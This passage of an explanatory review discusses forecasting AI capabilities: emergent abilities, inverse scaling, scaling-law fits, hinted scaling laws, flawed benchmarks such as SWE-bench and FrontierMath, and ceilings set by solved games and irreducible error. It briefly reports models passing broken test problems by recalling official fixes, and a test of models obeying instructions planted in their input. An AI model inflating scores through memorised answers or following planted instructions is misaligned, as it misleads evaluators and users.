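In 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, which introduced the idea that larger models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack (*Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). They called an ability emergent if models did no better than chance up to a certain scale and then did much better (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). These abilities included multi-step reasoning and translating after seeing a few examples. *Emergence* (2025) mentions a list of 137. If the claim was right, no one could predict what a larger model would be able to do from the results of small ones.

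In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked in the title of their reply whether these abilities were "a mirage", and argued that the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. In the ten-step example, the score for complete answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the accuracy per step rises gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes their evidence. On three tasks, the signs of a jump in one family of models disappeared when they changed the measure. They also found that most of the measures in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, showed no emergent abilities, and they produced artificial jumps in image-recognition systems by choosing a suitable measure. According to the survey, however, their criterion for a jump in BIG-Bench was very strict, which would make jumps look rarer.

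*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that scoring complete answers is wrong. Someone who needs the whole calculation to be correct will still see a jump in performance. Their argument matters to a forecaster because it suggests measuring something else in the small models, such as the probability they give to the correct answer. The forecaster must then convert that measure into the score people care about.

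But some jumps remain when the measure changes. Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a threshold, and then improved, even on continuous measures. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from models whose loss was still above the threshold. But once one series of models has crossed the threshold, the loss at which it did so might help predict when another series trained on similar text will cross it. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported jumps. It cites sharp changes within single training runs, both in continuous measures and in the models' internal workings.

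Schaeffer and colleagues were right that many of the original examples were weak evidence for sudden change, but forecasters can't assume from their result that every task has a smooth measure.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Language models sometimes do worse on a task as they get larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition, offered up to $250,000 in total for examples of such tasks. From over eighty entries, the organisers recognised eleven, which they had tested on models of up to 280 billion parameters.

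One winning task, called Redefine, tells the model to treat a number as text and not to calculate, then asks for the first digit of "998+109". The correct answer is 9. A model that does the addition gets 1107 and answers 1, so being better at arithmetic can make it worse at the task.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues repeated the tests with Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original tests. Scores still declined steadily on only four of the eleven tasks. On six, they fell and then rose, and on one they rose throughout. Someone who had extended the original declines would have predicted the wrong direction for seven of the tasks.

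Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distracting second task, such as the addition in Redefine. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do the distracting one, which lowers their scores, and large models learn to ignore it. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they had only four sizes of PaLM, so the shape of each curve is rough. Even with the reversal, the largest model was still no better, or hardly better, than the smallest on many of the six tasks.

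When the researchers put one solved example before each problem, the four remaining declines all became flat or turned upwards at the largest model size. A downward trend can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a forecast that assumes a fixed prompt may miss what users can get from the same model.

Performance can also improve with model size and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports this pattern on a task that tests whether models wrongly follow instructions planted in their input. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) warns that a decline can begin suddenly at a certain scale, even on a test where models had done well.

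The problem persists in newer models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave nine of the prize tasks to Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and found that longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference, but it did not vary model size. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 7.7% of problems from standard tests, and traced this to overthinking that a change of prompt could correct. For models that also read images, *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 tasks, including jigsaw puzzles, on which larger models sometimes did worse in at least three of the four model families it compared.

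### How often is the trend regular?

To find out how common reversals and jumps are, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy or jumped.

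Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring the loss can change which training data looks better. The earlier study had trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader collection. When they measured the loss on web text, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. This is probably because RedPajama includes code, so models trained on it have a low loss on code without being better at conversation.

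Even small differences in set-up could change the trend. Ten of the tasks also appeared in another study, and three of them showed clearly different trends there. On Commonsense QA, a multiple-choice test, scores followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A forecaster might have mistaken these limited data for evidence that the task was unpredictable.

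Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. They skipped the loss and predicted the score *Q* directly from training compute *C*, with the formula

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α,

where *A* and α are constants fitted separately for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted *Q* so that guessing counts as zero. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. If a model scores 0.30 and one with ten times the compute scores 0.50, the formula gives 0.67 for the next tenfold increase and 0.79 for the one after that.

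Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller models and used it to predict results for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve tests was about 2 percentage points, although it reached 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted score.

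These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because the two groups set different conditions for success.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46, including many from BIG-Bench | 12 popular tests |
| Training data | several collections | one fixed mixture at a time |
| Scores near guessing | count as part of the trend | left out of the fit |
| Regular trend | a straight line in transformed loss | a curve that can be S-shaped |

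Lourie and colleagues would count a task as irregular if scores stay near chance and then rise along an S-curve. Krajewski and colleagues could fit the rising part of such a curve, because they excluded models that scored less than five points above guessing. They say that forecasts become reliable only beyond a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, so the formula could not be used to forecast those scores.

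The Apple result is therefore useful to a developer who keeps the method and data fixed and whose small models have already begun to succeed. It is less useful to someone outside the company who knows only how much compute a competitor has bought. The 39% is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve in one study, not the success rate of forecasts, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may raise it.

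Neither result shows the highest score a model could reach. Krajewski and colleagues assume in their main formula that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly, so the forecast must approach 100% as compute grows. They also offer a variant with a lower maximum for tests with faulty questions.

A model's average score over many questions is easier to predict than its result on a single one. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average score on a set of programming problems using results from models with up to a thousandth of its compute. The average rose smoothly, but larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems.

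### The best score for a given amount of compute

Outsiders rarely know how a company trained its model, but they can look at what the best developers have achieved with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using the results of about 5,000 published models and more than 2,000 that they tested themselves. Most of these models had received post-training, which is further training after the main stage, for example to follow instructions or solve problems.

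For each of six tests, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed, and modelled this upper boundary as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. They divided the models from a public leaderboard into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and checked how many models in the next scored above it.

The share of models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four tests, which covered general reasoning, graduate-level science, professional knowledge and story-based puzzles. On hard mathematics problems, more new models than expected scored above the boundary, which kept rising. The boundary for following instructions also moved, but less.

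An error of two percentage points is large when only 2% of models should have been above the boundary. If the true share was 4%, twice as many models beat the boundary as planned. The count also doesn't measure how far above it they scored. The S-curve had an average error of 2.2 points in this check, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute, so knowing the compute helped, but not enormously.

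Zhang and colleagues also deliberately kept the check within the range of compute that the earlier period had covered, to avoid extrapolating. Their result shows that the best score for a known amount of compute can be stable from one period to the next, but it does not establish that the curve predicts the best score at ten times as much compute. The periods were short, too, about three months each after the first. In a longer test, with newly tested models released up to March 2026, the old boundaries mostly held, again with mathematics as the main exception.

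In mathematics, a relation that looked stable failed badly when methods improved. In a separate analysis based on parameter count and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. A forecaster who took the early boundary for a ceiling on small models would have been wrong by 91 points. On the professional knowledge test, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. By the end, small models had almost caught up with the best on mathematics, but larger models kept a clear advantage in knowledge.

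### Learning to predict from other training runs

All these methods require the forecaster to choose a curve. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to make the prediction instead. It learned from 144 published training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks at several stages. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicts the scores in the remaining 80%.

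The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for ordinary S-curves (logistic fits) from loss to score. Hu and colleagues even gave the S-curves the true future loss, so none of their error came from predicting loss from compute. The network also worked on 13 tasks left out of its training, and the ranges it gave to cover 80% of results contained 77.6% of them.

This comparison overstates the network's advantage, because the network was given early scores from the run it was predicting and the S-curves were not. Hu and colleagues found that a version using only those scores, with no information about loss, achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from learning how scores develop during a run. The method is therefore useful for deciding whether to continue training, but it can't forecast a model whose training hasn't started. It picked the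 better of two runs 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the S-curves. Hu and colleagues tested it only on classification tasks, where the model chooses among given answers, and these are easier to measure early in training than long calculations or programs.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) similarly notes that earlier work in general had not tested its scaling laws on hard reasoning tests such as graduate science and olympiad programming. Small models score close to zero on such tests, which is where the ten-step example suggests forecasting will be difficult.

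### Making hard tests measurable with hints

One way around scores of zero is to make the test easier by a controlled amount. Jones did this with Hex, using small boards to predict results on larger ones. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does it for language models by varying how much of a worked solution the model sees. The model is shown either the beginning of the solution or the whole solution with some words hidden.

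They found that extra help acts much like extra compute. In simplified form, their formula is

score = *B* + (*A* − *B*) · σ(β₁*c* + β₂*h* + β₃),

where *c* is the logarithm of compute, *h* is the amount of help, σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, and *B* and *A* are the lowest and highest scores. Since *c* and *h* enter the same sum, one unit of help is worth β₂/β₁ units of *c*. Small models with hints therefore trace out the part of the curve that large models will reach without them, and setting *h* to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

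In one series of models, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training compute reached 10²² operations. When given half the words of the solution as a hint, models with about a thousandth of that compute already scored above 7%. A formula that used scores with hints, fitted only to models with up to 10²⁰ operations, predicted the score of a model with 10²³, a thousand times more, to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same models without hints was 13 points too low.

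This forecast used a stronger form of hint, in which a more capable model that has seen the solution influences the choice of every word. Across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics and a very hard exam, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. In the most extreme case, two small models scored so close to zero that the standard curve predicted a score near 100% for the largest model in the family. The true score was 12%, and the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

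This is the most direct answer so far to the claim that a score of zero contains no information about what comes next. But it has been tried on only a few model families, all of which already existed, so van Adrichem and colleagues could look up the results they were predicting. Their forecasts for the GSM8K series also needed several training runs at most levels of compute. With one run at each level, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. When they used only the simpler hints, one kind gave forecasts that were much too high over long distances and the other much too low, so the average of the two was accurate partly because their errors cancelled.

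The method also needs a correct solution to each problem. Solutions are easy to get for school mathematics, but nobody can write hints for an unsolved problem.

### Can anyone forecast abilities from loss?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone, are much more sceptical of such forecasts. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book, they accept that extending a steady line for another year or two often works, and that one can do this with perplexity, another form of the training loss. But they argue that nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which level of chess-playing ability, so people have to "run the AI and find out".

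This is too strong if taken literally. Shen and colleagues used the loss from earlier training to predict how well held-out chess-playing language models would solve puzzles. Krajewski and colleagues predicted scores on a dozen tests to within a few points, and van Adrichem and colleagues did so for a model with a thousand times the compute. In each case, the researchers could estimate an ability before looking at the large model's result.

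They managed this because they had already measured the same ability in smaller models. Nobody derived the chess scores from the loss alone, and the relation Shen and colleagues found is for models trained on chess, not for a chatbot whose training data included some chess books. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that loss doesn't translate into ability in a fixed way. The models Ge and colleagues trained on different data mixtures are direct evidence for this.

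Their objection is strongest for abilities that nobody can yet test. They are concerned with the point at which an AI system could kill everyone, for which there are no small-model scores to extrapolate and no worked solution to turn into hints. They add that better algorithms can make the whole graph irrelevant, as happened with the mathematics boundary in Zhang and colleagues' data. For a narrow task with an agreed measure, a forecaster has much more evidence, but still needs to know whether the next model will use the same methods as the last.

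## Ceilings set by the test

Scores can approach 100% in Krajewski and colleagues' main formula, but on many tests even a perfect system would score lower. Answer keys contain mistakes, questions can have several defensible answers, and automatic graders sometimes reject correct work. A system can then keep improving at the task while its score hardly changes, and an S-curve fitted to the scores will level off at a maximum set by the test.

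Suppose that a share *f* of the questions is flawed. If a system answers a share *p* of the sound questions correctly, and gives the response the grader wants on a share *g* of the flawed ones, then

score = (1 − *f*) · *p* + *f* · *g*.

If a fifth of the questions are flawed and *g* is zero, no system can score above 80%. The flaws also reduce scores below that ceiling. A system that can do half of the sound questions scores 40%, and one that improves from 90% to 99% of them gains about 7 points instead of 9. But a system can score above 80% if it learned the expected answers in training or happens to share the key's mistakes, because *g* is then above zero.

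ImageNet is a well-known early case. Its answer key gave each photograph one correct label, although many photographs show several objects and some labels were wrong. For the 2020 paper *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Lucas Beyer and colleagues had people relabel the test photographs, and found that recent programs had improved less on the new labels than on the old ones. Part of the later progress on ImageNet therefore came from matching quirks of the original labels, which raises *g* without making a program better at recognising objects.

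### Sixty language tests

A test can also have too few questions to separate the leading models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested several models on 48 research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved only one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant.

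*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* examines how common saturation is in 60 text-based tests for language models, drawn mostly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. A test is saturated when the top scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest level the test allows. In a stagnant test, the top scores are also too close to tell apart but are not near that level, so better models may still raise them.

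Their saturation index compares the best score *s*₁ with the fifth-best score *s*₅:

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²), where SE² = (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *m*.

SE is the standard error of the gap, the typical size of a gap produced by chance alone, and *m* is the number of questions counted. *S* is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE. The researchers call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 tests, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

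By default, *m* is the square root of the actual number of questions, which keeps a few very large tests from dominating the comparison. This choice has a large effect. The following figures are for a test with 400 questions, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93%.

| | Default setting | Every question counted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the calculation (*m*) | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.5 points | 1.7 points |
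| Gap divided by standard error | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Saturation index | 0.93 (very high) | 0.24 (low) |

The same two scores put the test among the most saturated in one column and among the less saturated in the other. When the researchers made this change for all 60 tests, only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same one of five categories. The others all moved down, because counting every question can only lower the index. The paper gives enough detail on five tests to work out both values.

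| Test | Index, default setting | Index, every question counted |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Three of the five have high or very high saturation in the default setting, but when every question counts, only LiveBench does, and barely. The finding that nearly half of the tests are saturated therefore depends heavily on one setting. The ranking of the tests changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings, so the study is better evidence of which tests are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

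Neither setting is clearly right, because treating 400 questions as 20 discards most of the information in the test, while counting all 400 ignores other sources of noise, such as the wording of the prompt. A low index also doesn't guarantee that a test separates the leaders. In the example, the gap is 1.19 standard errors even with every question counted, which is below the 1.96 required by the usual 95% standard.

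The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. It uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99, but the best models scored only about 79% on it, and the researchers suspect that the models had stagnated there. A forecaster who took the index to mean that scores could go no higher might be badly wrong.

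Older tests were somewhat more saturated, although the trend in the index was not statistically significant. The index was high or very high for 42.9% of tests less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old. When the researchers considered many properties together, age and the number of questions were most consistently associated with saturation. Part of the association with size comes from the formula, because the same scores of 95% and 93% would give a default index of 0.70 instead of 0.93 if the test had 10,000 questions.

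Hiding the test questions did not seem to reduce saturation. The private tests were about as saturated as the public ones, but the study included only four private tests, compared with 56 public ones. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore gives developers little reason to stop hiding their questions. Tests written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age.

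The researchers also found documented problems, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data, in 40 of the 60 tests. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so people may simply have had longer to find their faults.

### Two audits of software tests

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a fault, and it solves the problem if the repaired program passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 from an earlier collection that contained many unfair problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

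Within two years the best scores were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the models or the test were responsible. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

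In 49 of these, the hidden checks require details that a correct repair does not need. One task is to make a program read a certain kind of annotation, but the checks require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the description. A repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the checks cover work that the description leaves out. For example, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the checks cover three. The last seven have other flaws.

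If no one could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. On that assumption, the top model had solved nearly 97% of the sound problems, and flaws in the test caused most of the slowdown.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes that the checks required but the problem description did not. OpenAI also got three models from different developers to reproduce parts of the official repairs or problem descriptions from memory. If all 31 problems are among the 82, the ceiling for a model with such knowledge is at least 449 out of 500, or about 90%. A rise from 83% to 90% could then be entirely due to memory, even though it would look like progress in programming.

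OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a similar audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems. After AI agents reviewed them, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken. Engineers who carried out a separate review judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems overall are broken.

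The best model had already scored 80.3%, above the 70% ceiling that the broken problems seem to imply. It failed only 144 problems, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 that the engineers called broken. Some broken problems are too easy to pass because their checks accept incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main fault in about 69 problems. That leaves at least 36 with other faults that the model passed anyway, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the official repair. Calculating a ceiling therefore requires knowing whether each fault raises or lowers the score, as well as the share of problems that are broken.

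### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems, written and checked by expert mathematicians. It originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 much harder ones in Tier 4. A program compares the model's final answer with the answer key.

In January 2026, Epoch found that one Tier 4 problem had been graded incorrectly. GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had answered it correctly but received no credit, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed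 7.

This change affects how to interpret the best scores on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give two of the later records on the original problems. The first and last figures are from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and the 88% is from Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post.

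| Version of Tier 4 | Model | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, at launch in July 2025 | best available | about 5% |
| Original | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| Original | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% |
| Original | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% |
| Corrected, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

Models were scored on 48 of the original 50 problems, because Epoch had published the other two as examples. If all 19 faulty problems were among the 48 and no model could get credit for them, the highest possible score was 29 out of 48, or about 60%. A model that solved 70% of the sound problems would then have scored about 42%. The faults were probably already lowering the record score of 38%, even though it was well below that ceiling.

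Comparing one model's scores on both versions measures the effect of the corrections more directly. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the original Tier 4 and about 72.5% on the corrected one. If it had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have risen from 17 out of 48 to 29 out of 41, or 71%. The corrections can therefore explain most of the doubling, but only in this most favourable case, so luck or a change in test conditions may also have contributed.

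Most of the rise since July 2025 is still real, because leaving out the faulty problems would have raised the launch score only from about 5% to about 8%. Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98% and calls the test saturated, and QbitAI reports that Epoch agrees.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro don't suggest one, since it solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld.

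### Estimating a ceiling beforehand

Eight months before the correction, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) estimated how much of the benchmark's Tiers 1 to 3 existing models could solve. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run. Over 32 runs it solved 46% at least once, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57%. Epoch guessed that unlimited runs would raise this to 70% at most. It allowed another 10% for faulty problems and concluded that the remaining 20% were probably beyond those models.

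The 10% was meant to be cautious, since Epoch's original estimate of the error rate was 7%. Epoch eventually corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in these tiers, or 43%. That leaves 57% sound, the same share that models had already solved. The match may be a coincidence, because a model can get credit on a faulty problem, but it undermines the conclusion that a fifth of the problems were too hard. Repeated runs can't distinguish a problem that is too hard from one with a wrong answer in the key. Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them, which is what one would expect in either case.

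An evaluator who wants to know the ceiling in advance needs people to recheck the questions, and can start with a random sample. If experts find faults in 10 of 100 questions, the true share of faulty questions is probably between 5% and 18%. The ceiling is then probably between 82% and 95%, assuming no system gets credit on faulty questions. Careful reviewers also overlook faults, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, and each one they miss makes the estimated ceiling too high.

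Strong systems make faulty problems much easier to find, because auditors can focus on the problems those systems fail. OpenAI could audit 138 problems instead of 500 because o3 reliably solved the rest. When Tier 4 came out, the best model failed about 95% of the problems, so its failures barely narrowed the search. Audits are therefore easiest and most reliable late in a test's life, when a forecast of its ceiling is least useful.

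Even then, audits take a lot of work. Six reviews of each of 138 problems make 828 reviews, and five reviews of each of the 286 flagged problems in SWE-bench Pro make 1,430. At an hour per review, the larger audit would take one engineer about nine months. Rechecking research mathematics takes longer, since a Tier 4 problem can take an expert weeks to solve. AI systems now do much of the initial search for flawed problems in both fields, but people still have to confirm the flaws.

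Some tests, such as chess games and proofs that a computer checks in Lean, need no answer key, so errors in a key can't limit their scores. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses Lean to test models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%). A mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean could still spoil a question. Nobody knows how many of the other 66 conjectures any system will be able to settle.

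## Ceilings set by the task

A test that contains no mistakes can still have a ceiling, because the task itself may limit how well any system can do. Researchers have proved where that limit is for a few games, but they can only estimate it for most prediction tasks. Meteorologists, for example, still disagree about how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather.

### Solved games

In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until the lines of play they needed reached those positions. This meant they did not have to examine all of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The proof provides a strategy that never loses, so no future program can average more than half a point per game against it.

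The work took 18 years. Schaeffer's program Chinook had won the man-machine world title in 1994, long before the work was finished, so the exact ceiling became known too late to help anyone forecast progress. The ceiling also applies only to games against a perfect opponent. Against weaker players, a program that sets traps may win more often than one that just never loses.

In poker the cards are hidden, so even a perfect player loses some hands. Perfect play means using a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues came very close to this for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even against the best possible opponent, their strategy would lose no more than about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand on average. They called the game "essentially" solved because someone who played 200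 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably tell the strategy from a perfect one.

### The rating of perfect chess

Chess has more than 10⁴⁴ positions, so a proof like the one for checkers is far out of reach. Most experts believe perfect play leads to a draw, but nobody has proved it. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan has estimated that a perfect player would have a rating of about 3600 on the human scale. He used a chess engine to measure how much players of different ratings lose through inaccurate moves, then extended the trend to zero loss. The estimate depends on the engine's evaluations of the moves, which are imperfect.

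Stockfish's rating of 3905 on one computer list doesn't refute this estimate, because the list has its own pool of players. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) notes that if every player in a pool improved by the same amount, no rating would change. Jones could measure the distance to perfect play in Hex because he had a perfect player to test against, which chess lacks. He also points out that Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C by a predictable margin. Real programs need not follow this rule.

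Draws make the top of the scale even harder to interpret. Suppose chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and a program playing a perfect opponent draws some games and loses the rest.

| Share of games drawn | Average score | Elo below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 191 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 70 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 35 |
| 98% | 0.49 | 7 |

A chess program that draws 98% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest is only 7 Elo points weaker, even if it misjudges many positions, because a drawn position often leaves room for small mistakes. Ratings are already compressed in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and may consult computers. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that draws are nearly inevitable among the strongest correspondence players. Their ratings stagnated and no longer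 separated them well, so the sport's governing body commissioned a new rating system.

People who test chess engines often start games from unbalanced positions to avoid draws, and this spreads the ratings out again. The rating of perfect play therefore depends on the starting positions and the opponents, so a single number for it would mean little.

### Irreducible error

Most tasks have no perfect strategy to compute, but irreducible error may still limit performance. Suppose 100 people submit identical loan applications and 80 of them later repay. A program that sees only the applications can be right at most 80% of the time, by predicting that everyone will repay.

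For a task with two labels, 0 and 1, let η(*x*) be the share of cases with input *x* that carry label 1. The lowest possible error rate is

*R** = average over all inputs of min(η(*x*), 1 − η(*x*)).

Statisticians call this the Bayes error. *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023) defines it as the greatest lower bound on the error of all classifiers, and divides the rest of a system's error into two parts:

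error = *R** + approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error comes from the limits of the type of model. For example, a program that can draw only straight lines can't fit a ring of dots. Estimation error comes from learning with limited data. When a system predicts a number and is scored by squared error, the irreducible error is the average variance in outcomes among cases with the same inputs. The constant *E* in a scaling law is an attempt to estimate irreducible error from training runs.

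A new input can raise the ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the lender also learns whether each applicant has a steady job. Of the 75 who do, 74 repay, and of the 25 who don't, 6 repay. Predicting repayment for the first group and default for the second gives 7 errors in 100, so the ceiling rises from 80% to 93%. Error can therefore be irreducible with a given set of inputs even if the outcome isn't random.

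### Why the floor is hard to measure

If every input appeared many times, researchers could estimate *R** by counting the labels each one received. In practice a photograph or a medical record usually appears once, with one label, so they have to estimate *R** from cases that are similar but not identical. A simple method gives each case the label of its nearest neighbour in the data. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, with two labels and unlimited data, the error of this method is between *R** and 2*R**(1 − *R**). If the nearest-neighbour method is wrong 32% of the time, *R** could be anywhere from 20% to 32%.

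With limited data, an example's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, which adds uncertainty. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares several estimators and gives minimum sample sizes that depend on the number of features. It warns that developers can find it very hard to tell when the data, rather than their classifier, is the problem.

Another approach is to have several people label each case and use their answers to estimate the probability of each label. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates the floor from such probabilities, without using the inputs. It finds that noise in the labels makes the estimate inaccurate unless one corrects for the noise. Suppose 80% of people would give a comment label 1, so the floor is 20%. With one person per comment, there can be no disagreement, so the estimated floor is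 zero. With three people, the minority share averages 16%, so the estimate is still too low.

Even a careful estimate may give only a bound. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines GoEmotions, a collection of online comments that people labelled with emotions, and concludes that at least 33% of one classifier's error is irreducible. The estimate was about 38% with the default settings but 34% with others, so the researchers claim only the lower figure. The minimum error also varies by label, from 0.3% for grief to 21.8% for "neutral", partly because grief is rare and a program can usually be right by not applying that label. Some of the disagreement between people may be carelessness, in which case better labels would lower the minimum.

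### Lorenz's argument about the weather

Weather forecasters start a simulation from measurements of the atmosphere, and errors in those measurements grow as the simulation runs. In a simple chaotic system, small errors double at a fixed rate. If they double every two days, halving the initial error always adds two days to the forecast, so better instruments could extend it indefinitely.

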